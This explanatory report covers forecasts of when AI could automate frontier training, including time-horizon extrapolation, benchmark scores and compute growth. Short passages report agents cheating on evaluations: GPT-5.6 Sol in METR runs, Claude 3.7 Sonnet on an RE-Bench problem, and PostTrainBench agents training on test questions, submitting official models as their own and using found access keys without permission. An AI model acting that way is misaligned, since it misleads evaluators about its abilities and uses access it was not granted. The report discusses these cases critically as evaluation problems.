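### Cheating

METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026, ranged from about 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

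A strong model fails few tasks, so counting cheating as success removes most of its failures, and the curve may not reach 50% until far beyond the longest task. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times as long as any task in the TH1.1 suite, so it depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on observed performance.

There is no obviously correct way to score a run in which the model cheats. A failing score understates the model's ability if it could have done the task honestly, but a passing score gives it credit for work it didn't do.

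### Errors in level and errors in slope

Suppose an error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, *k*. It moves the whole trend line up or down, and the forecast date changes by

doubling time × log₂ *k*.

If every measured horizon is off by the same factor, the projected date shifts by a fixed amount, however distant the milestone. With a doubling time of four months, the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler gives for a systematic error in human times shifts the date by about five months, and a tenfold error shifts it by about 13 months. This is why Moss's large correction to the 80% horizons changes his dates by only about a year.

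An error in the trend's slope matters more the further away the milestone is. A milestone ten doublings away would be reached in 40 months if the doubling time is four months, and in 70 months if it is seven.

The long-run slope seems fairly secure. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, which carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation, widened the models' confidence intervals by 14% but barely changed the doubling time. Kwa explains that errors of this kind have little effect because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds hardly affects the slope. Even an error that grew with task length would not change the doubling time much.

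That argument is weaker for the recent trend, which covers a narrower range and depends heavily on long tasks that METR never timed. Kwa passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the estimated lengths of those tasks could have led METR to misjudge the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, but lacks the data to check. Their quick times would make those tasks look too short, and the true trend would be steeper than the measured one. The measured trend could instead be too steep if companies have trained more each year on tasks like those in the tests, because scores would then have risen faster than general ability.

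The definition of the horizon can change the trend's slope even more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% threshold with the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. However, it depends on where the human and AI curves of reliability against task length cross, and when their slopes are similar, a small improvement in the AI moves that point a long way. It also depends on the human failure rate, which is doubtful if many testers failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

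Kwa still defends the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the resulting forecast that AI will reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. The faster trend since 2024 would bring that date forward considerably. Kwa cares much less about the exact horizon of any one model.

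## Extending the time-horizon trend to a date

The wait for a target horizon is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still to go. With D as the doubling time, h₀ as today's horizon and H as the target, that is:

t = D × log₂(H ÷ h₀).

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A work-month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings beyond that, and a work-year of 2,000 hours is 7.4. The table multiplies these counts by the three doubling times from METR's TH1.1 suite.

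| Doubling time | Models in the fit | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 338 days (January 2027) | 657 days (November 2027) |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 498 days (June 2027) | 967 days (September 2028) |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 745 days (February 2028) | 1,447 days (January 2030) |

METR's chart for this suite ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* notes. *The Customer Is the Builder* gives that model's horizon as 17.4 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. The first figure is above the 16 hours that METR considers reliable. Counting from the model's release in early April 2026, and assuming that both horizons double at the same rate, the dates are:

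| Doubling time | Work-month at 50% | Work-month at 80% | Work-year at 50% | Work-year at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 | July 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | April 2028 | September 2028 | August 2029 |
| 196 days | January 2028 | May 2029 | December 2029 | April 2031 |

The 50% dates barely differ from those in the first table. Going from 12 hours to 17.4 in two months is a doubling about every 114 days, which is within the range of the three trends, though two measurements this uncertain can't confirm any of them. METR reported a doubling time of about 110 days for its new suite, TH2. Applying that rate to a starting point from a different suite would put the work-month around April 2027 and the work-year around April 2028.

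### What moves the date most

Raising the target from a work-month to a work-year adds 3.6 doublings, which take about 10 months at the fastest of the three rates and 23 months at the slowest. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds 2.5 doublings, or between 7 and 16 months.

Using the trend since 2019 instead of the trend since 2024 makes every projected wait 2.2 times as long. Starting from Opus 4.6, a time horizon of one work-month would arrive 13 months later, and a horizon of one work-year would arrive 26 months later.

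The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours makes every date five and a half months later, and starting from 66 hours makes every date more than ten months earlier.

No choice of which years to fit is neutral. A longer period provides more data but includes models built before companies were trying to make agents. METR thinks the faster growth since 2024 may have come from training models to take many actions in sequence. The faster growth could continue, or it could have been a one-time boost from easy improvements, in which case growth will slow again.

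### Published extrapolations

In March 2025, METR extended the trend since 2019 and projected that AI agents would reach a time horizon of one work-month between late 2028 and early 2031. A later revision of the paper, which included newer models, moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, or as early as the start of 2027 if the 2024–2025 trend continued. The researchers calculated the revised range by randomly altering their data, so it doesn't account for a change in the trend or for differences between the tests and real work, which they thought caused most of their uncertainty.

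*The Customer Is the Builder* (October 2026) repeats the exercise with models up to 2026. It fits one line to frontier models since 2023 and another to those since 2019, then resamples the models 10,000 times and records when each new line crosses the target. The trend since 2023, with a doubling time of 129 days, reaches a 50% horizon of one work-month around September 2027, with a range from April 2027 to February 2028. The trend since 2019 gets there in November 2028. At 80% success, the trend since 2023 reaches a work-month in September 2028 and a work-year in January 2030, while the trend since 2019 reaches them in August 2030 and August 2032.

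These dates are later than those in the tables above, despite similar doubling times, because the formula starts from the newest model, whereas a fitted line runs through the middle of all the points. In February 2026 the line since 2023 was at roughly seven hours, below the 12 hours METR measured for Opus 4.6. Starting from Opus 4.6 assumes that its lead over the trend will last, while starting from the line assumes that it was a lucky measurement or an unusually good model, and that later models will fall back towards the trend. The choice of starting point shifts the work-month date by about three months on the trend since 2023 and nine months on the trend since 2019.

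The paper also tests how well an older trend would have predicted later models. A line fitted to the frontier models released before February 2025 underestimated the time horizons of all eight that followed, typically by a factor of 3.6. So the older trend was too slow for this period, though that doesn't mean the newer one will hold.

Of the three, only Chan and colleagues, writing in September 2026, extrapolate to AI research itself. They tentatively project that AI will automate months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. In a note, they explain that they extend METR's trend since 2024, which has a doubling time of about three months, until the horizon reaches several months of expert time.

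Their date is surprisingly late for that method. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a three-month doubling time gives a horizon of nearly five work-years by mid-2028. A doubling time of 131 days gives about seven work-months, which is closer to what they describe. They may have allowed extra time for the difference between test tasks and research projects, but they don't say so in the note.

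### Superexponential growth

All these dates assume that the doubling time stays constant. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes D days and each later doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before. The doublings then take D, D(1 − r), D(1 − r)² and so on. The first n of them take

D × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) ÷ r.

As n increases, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches D ÷ r. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into D ÷ r days, after which the horizon is infinite. With a first doubling of 131 days and an r of 10%, that takes 1,310 days.

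The table applies the formula to Opus 4.6, with a first doubling of 131 days in every row.

| Reduction per doubling (r) | Work-month | Work-year | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | June 2027 | September 2028 | Never |
| 5% | May 2027 | May 2028 | April 2033 |
| 10% | April 2027 | January 2028 | September 2029 |
| 20% | February 2027 | July 2027 | November 2027 |

An r of 10% makes the date for a work-month horizon only two months earlier, because fewer than four doublings remain and the early ones are hardly any shorter. The date for a work-year horizon becomes more than eight months earlier. At 20%, the choice of target hardly matters, because the trend reaches an infinite horizon only nine months after it reaches a work-month.

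The data provide little evidence about r. Doubling times are shorter in fits that start later, as they would be under superexponential growth, but a single jump in the pace of progress in 2024 would produce the same pattern. METR's hyperbolic curve fitted poorly, but this doesn't rule out an r of 5% or 10%, because each doubling in a simple hyperbola takes half as long as the one before, which is an r of 50%.

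The main argument for superexponential growth is therefore theoretical. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* points out that people don't seem to have a maximum task length. A good programmer can write both short and long programs, and a poor programmer can write neither. People manage long projects by splitting them into stages, remembering what they have done, and changing the plan when something goes wrong. Once an AI has these general skills, a project ten times as long may require few new ones. The post predicts that going from one second to one day takes more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although each step is about 16 or 17 doublings.

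An AI with no maximum task length would have an infinite horizon, but this doesn't determine how the horizon would grow before then. It could double at a steady rate for years and then rise sharply when researchers solve a specific problem, such as long-term memory.

A simple model of mistakes also suggests that the horizon could keep doubling steadily. Suppose an agent has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of a task. Its 50% horizon is then ln 2 divided by that chance. A 12-hour horizon corresponds to a 5.8% chance per hour, a work-month to 0.4% and a work-year to 0.035%. Each doubling requires the agent to halve its rate of fatal mistakes, and the horizon becomes infinite only if the rate reaches zero. (The model is rough. It implies that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and METR's measurements put it between a quarter and a sixth.)

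The disagreement is largely about whether agents will learn to notice and fix their own mistakes. If they do, few mistakes will cause a task to fail, and longer tasks will give agents more time to recover as well as more chances to go wrong.

An infinite time horizon is more plausible than it sounds, because a time horizon measures only the length of task at which an AI starts to fail and so has no physical limit. By contrast, Chan and colleagues add up a similar series of shrinking doubling times for the quality of AI software after full automation, and warn that such equations break down in the limit because hardware can only run so fast.

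### The S-curve objection

The trend could also flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025:

*h* = γ × σ(δ₁ × date + δ₂).

Here γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ determine how fast and when the curve rises. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, and slows after that. Their fit put the inflection point at 6 June 2025, so growth would already have been slowing when they wrote. They report that METR's own sigmoid fit had put the inflection point far in the future.

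How each fit measures error may explain some of this difference. METR fitted its exponential trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so being wrong by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, so a ten-minute error counts the same however long a model's horizon is. The models before GPT-4 all had horizons of less than ten minutes, so they barely affect this second fit, which depends mostly on models from 2024 and 2025.

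Later models have not followed the curve. The ceiling of a sigmoid is twice its height at the inflection point. METR's original suite gave a horizon of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 that August. If the inflection point fell between them, in June, the curve would level off at three to five hours, or at four to seven hours using the TH1.1 figures. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, eight months later, was 12 hours. The simple sigmoid looks wrong, even allowing for the doubts about that figure.

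Their second model is harder to dismiss. It multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning, the ability to work through a problem step by step before answering. Companies began training models specifically for reasoning in 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1. The inflection points are in November 2024 for the language model and June 2026 for reasoning. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

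The TH1.1 data end with a model released in April, which is too early to test this. METR's November results, which showed some capabilities still growing exponentially on TH2, count against a plateau. But a line fitted over a longer period could hide a few months of slower growth.

Ge and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a product of several sigmoids with staggered inflection points grows exponentially at first, then more and more slowly as each component levels off, and finally stops. On this view, the trend has continued because reasoning arrived as gains from larger models were running out, and extending it assumes another breakthrough of that size. They offer this as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast, and acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data they had fitted.

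Fitting a curve to the time horizons alone cannot show in advance whether growth will stay exponential or level off, because a sigmoid far below its ceiling is almost identical to an exponential. Forecasters can estimate the ceiling from the data only once growth has begun to slow.

### Choosing a target for frontier training

METR chose one month partly because new employees start to be useful after about a month, once they have learned how the company works. That is a sensible reason to expect economic effects, but it has little to do with training runs. The AI Futures Project considered a human lifetime and infinity as possible measures of the human level, and found neither very principled.

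One forecaster's 80% range for the horizon a superhuman coder would need was 16 to 4,000 hours, which spans eight doublings, or nearly three years at 131 days each. Eli Lifland's range extended to 1,200 years. He thought METR's tasks might be so much easier than real work that an AI would need an enormous measured horizon to handle real projects lasting a few months. If those are working years, reaching 1,200 would take 17.6 doublings from Opus 4.6, or a little over six years. Even this wait would be fairly short because the trend is exponential, but the trend would have to continue for more doublings than METR has observed since GPT-2.

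The essay *The “Length” of “Horizons”* rejects the idea of a target length. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes no sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Inventing a new model architecture may differ in kind from routine programming, in which case no amount of routine programming would add up to it. The essay compares METR's extrapolation to using Stone Age canoeing records to predict the first Moon landing.

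A commenter on the essay argues that a trend can predict well without a theory behind it, and the essay accepts that crude measures sometimes predict well. This defence works best for predicting the horizon on similar tasks. It is much weaker for predicting when AI could run a training programme, because nobody has yet observed the horizon at which that happens.

A training run has no obvious length on METR's scale. Pretraining can take three months, but people spend most of that time waiting for the chips. Adding up everyone's hours doesn't work either, because much of the work is separate jobs done in parallel. A work-week horizon might be enough at the execution level, where people design the run and agents carry it out, since many faults take an engineer hours rather than months to fix. A work-year seems more reasonable at the design level, where agents also work out the recipe, because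 one decision may depend on months of experiments, though both figures are guesses.

OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks but only 35% of launching tasks, which suggests that even the execution level needs more than one time horizon. On a typical METR curve, a single horizon could explain both rates only if launching a run took people about seven times as long as a monitoring task. Otherwise, launches are harder for some reason other than length.

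The right success rate depends on how serious a failure would be. When results are easy to check, 50% can be enough, because five independent attempts will produce at least one success 97% of the time. A company can't afford five attempts at a three-month pretraining run. If a training programme had five stages that all had to succeed, agents with a 50% chance at each would complete it 3% of the time. For an even chance overall, they would need 87% at each stage. On a typical METR curve, the 87% horizon is nearly seven times shorter than the 50% horizon, which delays the date by about a year at a doubling time of 131 days.

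## Scores on machine-learning engineering tests

A time horizon covers software work in general, and nobody knows how long a horizon an agent would need to manage a training run. Other tests cover parts of the job itself, such as preparing data, writing training code or improving a small model. These tests resemble AI research more closely than most of METR's tasks do, but most of their scores are harder to extrapolate because they have a ceiling.

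### Engineering against the clock

RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems that METR also uses in its time-horizon suite. Each comes with a starting solution that the agent has to improve, for example by making training code run faster. A score of 0 means the agent made no improvement, and a score of 1 means it matched a reference solution by the problem's author. Scores can exceed 1.

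Human experts attempt the same problems, so researchers can compare people and agents after the same number of hours. Lifland and Jurkovic give the median human score as 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Short time limits favour the agents, presumably because people need much of the first two hours to understand the problem. In early 2025 the best AI score was about 0.6, slightly below the median expert's eight-hour score. It came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could make several attempts and keep the best.

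These AI scores cover only five of the seven problems. Lifland and Jurkovic left out one on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated, and another that an agent with many attempts could solve by luck. Omitting the second is unfortunate because it tests a central part of designing a frontier model, which is using small experiments to choose the settings for a larger training run.

A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 usually passed METR's threshold on four of the problems. That threshold is only an average human score, so passing it doesn't mean the model had saturated RE-Bench. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at an average score of 1.5, which they estimate would beat about 95% of human attempts.

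*MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) tests a broader and more old-fashioned kind of engineering. It uses 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a given dataset. The agent gets the data, a description of the problem, one graphics chip (GPU) and 24 hours. It submits a file of predictions, which a program scores against the human leaderboard. Medals follow Kaggle's rules, so in a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. An agent's overall score is the percentage of its attempts that win any medal.

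The best agent in October 2024, based on OpenAI's o1-preview, won a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each and 34.1% with eight. The agents managed their computers badly, running commands that exhausted the memory and rarely considering how long their code would take. GPT-4o did about as well with no GPU (9.1%) as with one (8.7%) or two (10.2%), so its score is almost no evidence of whether it could use a large cluster.

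A year later, *The FM Agent* (2025) reported a system that beat every agent in its comparison on all of MLE-bench's measures. Nearly all the system's submissions were valid, compared with 83% of o1-preview's. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues point out that the human competitors often had older tools than the agents. A medal on MLE-bench therefore doesn't mean an agent would beat today's competitors.

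### Replicating research

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers. The agent reads a paper and writes all the code from scratch. It may search the web but not look at the paper's original code. The researchers then run its program on a fresh machine, so it can't get credit for results it typed in rather than computed.

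Each paper has a marking scheme, written with one of its authors, that divides the work into small pass-or-fail requirements, 8,316 in total across the papers. Each paper's requirements form a tree in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the branches below it. Suppose a paper has two results, one weighted twice as heavily as the other. An agent that meets half the requirements for the heavier result and all of them for the lighter one scores 67%. A language model marks the attempts because a person would need tens of hours per paper. On a set of attempts that experts had also marked, it achieved an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.83 out of 1.

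In April 2025 the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, people with doctoral-level training in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts, while o1 scored 26.6%. o1 scored 43.4% on an easier version that grades the code without running it, which suggests that writing plausible code was easier than getting an experiment to work. The agents' programs ran for an average of only five and a half minutes, although the researchers allowed 12 hours.

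Another test, CORE-Bench, gives agents the original code and data, which makes reproducing results much easier. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and saturated the test fifteen months later.

### Training a language model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a company's own work because it tests post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. It gave agents a small pretrained model, one benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on a single H100, a common AI training GPU. The agents had to find training data and choose their methods themselves. There were 28 combinations of four pretrained models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, function calling (using software tools correctly), creative writing and health advice.

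In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a model that initially solved none of the coding problems it tried. The agent downloaded a dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and started training. After nearly six hours, training timed out. The agent cut the dataset from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, trained again, fixed a missing file, and did one more round of training. The final model solved 37.3% of the problems.

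The researchers average each agent's scores over the four models, then combine the seven benchmarks using weights proportional to

1 ÷ (official model's score − pretrained model's score).

The official model is the version the developer post-trained. The formula gives more weight to benchmarks where the developer's post-training produced smaller gains, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as function calling.

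Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% in November, and Opus 4.6 reached 23.2% in February 2026. The pretrained models scored 7.5% without further training, and the official versions scored 51.1%. Showing the pretrained models a few worked examples raised their score to 18.1%, so some of the agents' apparent progress may have come from teaching a model to answer in the right format.

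Newer agents do considerably better. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) reports results for Qwen3-4B, one of the four models. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the model's score from 4.5% to 36.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 raised it to 30.8%, compared with 44.8% for the official version. Sol closed 79% of the gap, whereas Opus 4.6 had closed 36% across all four models. Sol's models beat the official one at function calling, 93.5% to 84%, but scored only 13.6% in creative writing, where the official model scored 49.2%.

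Even if the agents matched the official score, they would not have matched the official post-training, because the developers spent thousands of GPU-hours making one model good at many things, including safety, while the agents trained a separate model for each benchmark.

Scores also depend on the software around the model. Rank and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored about 20% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in an open-source one. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes later systems that improved scores by organising the search for data or requiring the agent to plan and log its work. The paper also generates post-training tasks for training the agents themselves. As with METR's tasks, such training could raise agents' scores faster than their wider ability.

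Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, submitting an official model instead of their own, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. When the judge, another language model, detected banned training data or a substituted model, the run received the pretrained model's score. In a real training run, an agent that did these things could leave a company with a model much worse than its test results suggested.

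Speedruns focus on pretraining. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Between June 2024 and May 2025 they reduced the time from 45 minutes to under three. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the successive records into 19 tasks. The agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the next, with or without hints about what the human did. Its score is the fraction of the speedup it recovers:

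(old record − agent's time) ÷ (old record − new record).

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reaches nine scores 0.5. Agents based on models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, struggled even when given detailed hints. Some of these human improvements matter well beyond the competition, including a training method called Muon that later helped with much larger models.

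Anthropic runs a similar task whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Anthropic reports an average speedup of about 3x for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and about 52x for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

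The speedup rose from 3x to 52x in 11 months, which is about four doublings and cut the running time from a third of the original to about 2%. However, the company reports its own results on a private task. The size of the speedup also depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so the same gain wouldn't be possible on code that experts had already optimised.

Newer tests leave more room for improvement. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 35% on the RSI Index, a set of five tasks in autonomous language-model research and development (Vals AI, *Claude Fable 5.1*, 4 September 2026). The previous leader, Claude Opus 5, had scored 32%.

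### Extrapolating a score with a ceiling

A score that can't exceed a fixed maximum can't grow exponentially for long. Forecasters therefore often fit a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Ge and colleagues fitted to time horizons. With L as the ceiling, k as the steepness and the midpoint as the date when the score reaches half of L, the curve can be written as

ln(score ÷ (L − score)) = k × (date − midpoint).

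The left side compares the part of the range that models have covered with the part that remains. It rises in a straight line, so a forecaster can fit the line and read off the date when models would reach a chosen score.

PostTrainBench provides a rough illustration. On a scale where the pretrained models score 0% and the official models score 100%, Sonnet 4.5 reached 5.5% in September 2025 and Opus 4.6 reached 36% in February 2026. The ratio of the range covered to the range remaining rose almost tenfold, from 0.058 to 0.56, in a little over four months. Reaching 90% requires a ratio of 9, which is another 16-fold increase. At the same rate, that would take about five months, until July 2026.

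The curve predicts about 85% for mid-June. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol that month, and *TrainExplorer* reports that it scored 79% on Qwen3-4B. The prediction looks good, but it is based on only two data points, and the later result covers only one of the four models. Agents have also already beaten the official score on function calling, so that score isn't a true ceiling.

The choice of ceiling can change the projected date considerably. In an invented example, the best RE-Bench score doubled from 0.3 to 0.6 over the past year. The table shows how long the score would then take to reach 1.5.

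| Assumed ceiling | Wait until a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 24 months |
| 2.0 | 26 months |
| 1.75 | 32 months |
| 1.67 | 35 months |
| 1.55 | 48 months |
| 1.5 | Never |

The wait grows rapidly as the ceiling is set closer to the target, because the curve flattens near its ceiling. Lifland and Jurkovic used ceilings centred on 2.0 in their fit, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and predicted saturation in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted their date by around half a year. However, the ceilings that RE-Bench's creators estimated for the individual problems average about 1.67. Using that average in the invented example adds nine months to the wait.

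Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, and the highest achievable score may be lower. A perfect score on MLE-bench would require a medal in all 75 competitions, and only nine people have ever won that many Kaggle medals. On PaperBench, mistakes by the automated marker could lower the score of even a perfect replication.

The fit stops being useful once models approach the ceiling. If a model starts at 50% of the maximum and the left side of the equation rises by one each year, the score goes to 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The underlying improvement is the same each year, but the last gain is only about three points, which random variation between runs can easily hide. After that, the curve predicts only that scores will stay near the maximum, not when models will manage harder work, so Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate the time from RE-Bench saturation to a superhuman coder separately.

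### How much of a training run the tests cover

| Test | Parts of a training run it covers | Important parts it omits |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Writing and speeding up training code, small experiments | Large codebases, runs lasting weeks |
| MLE-bench | Preparing data, training and tuning predictive models | Language-model pretraining, large clusters |
| PaperBench | Building and running experiments from a description | Choosing the experiments |
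| PostTrainBench | Selecting data, post-training, checking scores | Pretraining, broad capabilities, safety testing |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Pretraining methods and efficient code | Data collection, post-training, faults in large clusters |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Making existing training code faster | Choosing the model's design or purpose |

These tests use far less compute than frontier training. PostTrainBench allows ten GPU-hours per run, while training on 1,000 chips for three months would take about 2.2 million, and frontier companies use many more chips than that. Some problems hardly occur in small runs, such as failed connections between machines or an instability that appears only in a large model. An agent could get excellent scores on all these tests without having dealt with either.

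Agents can also fail on these tests and try again at little expense. Renting the GPU for a PostTrainBench run costs at most about $30, and when Opus 4.5 lost nearly six hours to a training run that timed out, it tried a smaller one. Several tests count the best of many attempts, but a company can't afford many attempts at a pretraining run that lasts months.

In most of these tests, an agent can also measure its progress within minutes or hours. PaperBench is harder in this respect, because the agent never sees the marking scheme and has to work out which results matter. In a frontier run, the effects of a poor choice of data may not show until post-training, months later, when it may be hard to trace them to that choice.

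None of the tests lets the agent decide what is worth doing. PostTrainBench and the speedruns without hints leave the method open, so they cover a little of the design level of autonomy, but people chose the benchmark and the target in advance. Anthropic acknowledges a large remaining gap in Claude's judgement about goals, even though Claude matches or beats skilled people at carrying out well-specified experiments.

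### What a saturated test implies

If agents saturate a test of training code, forecasters can no longer argue for a late date on the grounds that agents can't write or optimise such code, but they can still argue that the rest of the job will take years. Lifland and Jurkovic expected agents that had saturated RE-Bench to need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks, though they would sometimes do hours of work with little help.

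A low score doesn't rule out autonomous training either. Zhao and colleagues call reproducing known results a necessary skill for an autonomous researcher, which seems right for the design and successor levels. But at the execution level, an agent might be able to run training with well-tested code even if it couldn't invent a good post-training method in ten hours.

The importance of saturating these tests depends partly on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental: researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If so, these tests measure many of the skills that move the field forward, and agents that saturate them would remove much of the need for human engineers. The argument is weaker for problems that appear only at full scale, since no small test includes them.

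A METR report published in November 2026, based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff, suggests that important gaps remain. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, whose summary appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The report came seven months after Mythos Preview's 52x speedup, so performance far above human level on one part of the work had not made the company's models capable of running the whole process.

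## Growth in training compute and efficiency

Some forecasts extrapolate from the inputs to AI models, mainly training compute, rather than from time horizons or test scores. They assume that more of these inputs will keep producing better models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) reports that compute-based forecasts now put artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 2030s, defining AGI as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also calls for independent researchers to test the forecasting models as rigorously as climate scientists test theirs.

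### Effective compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have grown about 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar about 1.5x a year, which multiply to roughly the same rate.

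Algorithms also become more efficient. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is physical compute times efficiency, so their growth factors multiply. The table combines 5x growth in physical compute with two possible rates of efficiency gain.

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute | Orders of magnitude per year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
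|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 15x | 1.18 | 3.4 years |
| 6x | 30x | 1.48 | 2.7 years |

Doubling the efficiency gain brings the date forward by only about eight months, because it adds just 0.3 orders of magnitude a year.

Forecasters assume that capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of capability. Since effective compute grows exponentially, capability should rise in a straight line over time. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has done this since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, gaining 14 points a year. If effective compute grew 15x a year, each tenfold increase added about 12 points, and if it grew 30x, about 9.5. But models without reasoning have gained only 6 points a year. Either reasoning greatly increased efficiency or the gain from a tenfold increase isn't constant.

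Efficiency is much harder to measure than physical compute, partly because companies keep their methods secret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves 2x to 6x a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts scores from many benchmarks on one scale and reports higher but broadly consistent estimates. Efficiency can make a large difference to individual models. For example, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

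### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument of this kind in June 2024. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he called it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

He began with the four years of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He then estimated how many orders of magnitude of growth in effective compute had produced that progress, and how many more would follow by the end of 2027.

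| Orders of magnitude | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Total | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |

He reasoned that another jump of similar size would take models from the level of a smart high-school student to that of an expert. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obstacles that stop a model from using abilities it already has. For example, GPT-4 could think coherently for only a few hundred tokens, which he equated to a few minutes of human thought. If models learned to use millions of tokens, that would be like thinking for several months. He couldn't put these gains on the same scale as the others but thought they were roughly as large.

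The inputs have mostly grown as fast as he forecast. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 12 to 60 times the estimates he used for GPT-4. If that grows 5x a year, the largest run at the end of 2027 would use about 700 to 3,500 times as much compute as GPT-4, near or above the top of his range. Outsiders can't check compute growth well, because Epoch has had little data on closed models since early 2025. His forecast for efficiency growth, half an order of magnitude (3.2x) a year, is within the published estimates. Unhobbling went at least as well as he expected, since the first reasoning models arrived three months after the essay.

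He also warned that companies were running out of internet text to train on, and that progress could stall if they found no way around this. Progress hasn't stalled so far, perhaps because reinforcement learning and synthetic data reduced the need for new text.

The threshold is the weakest part of the argument, as in other forecasts based on effective compute. Aschenbrenner bases it on comparing models to schoolchildren, which he admits is highly imperfect. GPT-4 beat most high-school students in exams but couldn't do many things those students find easy.

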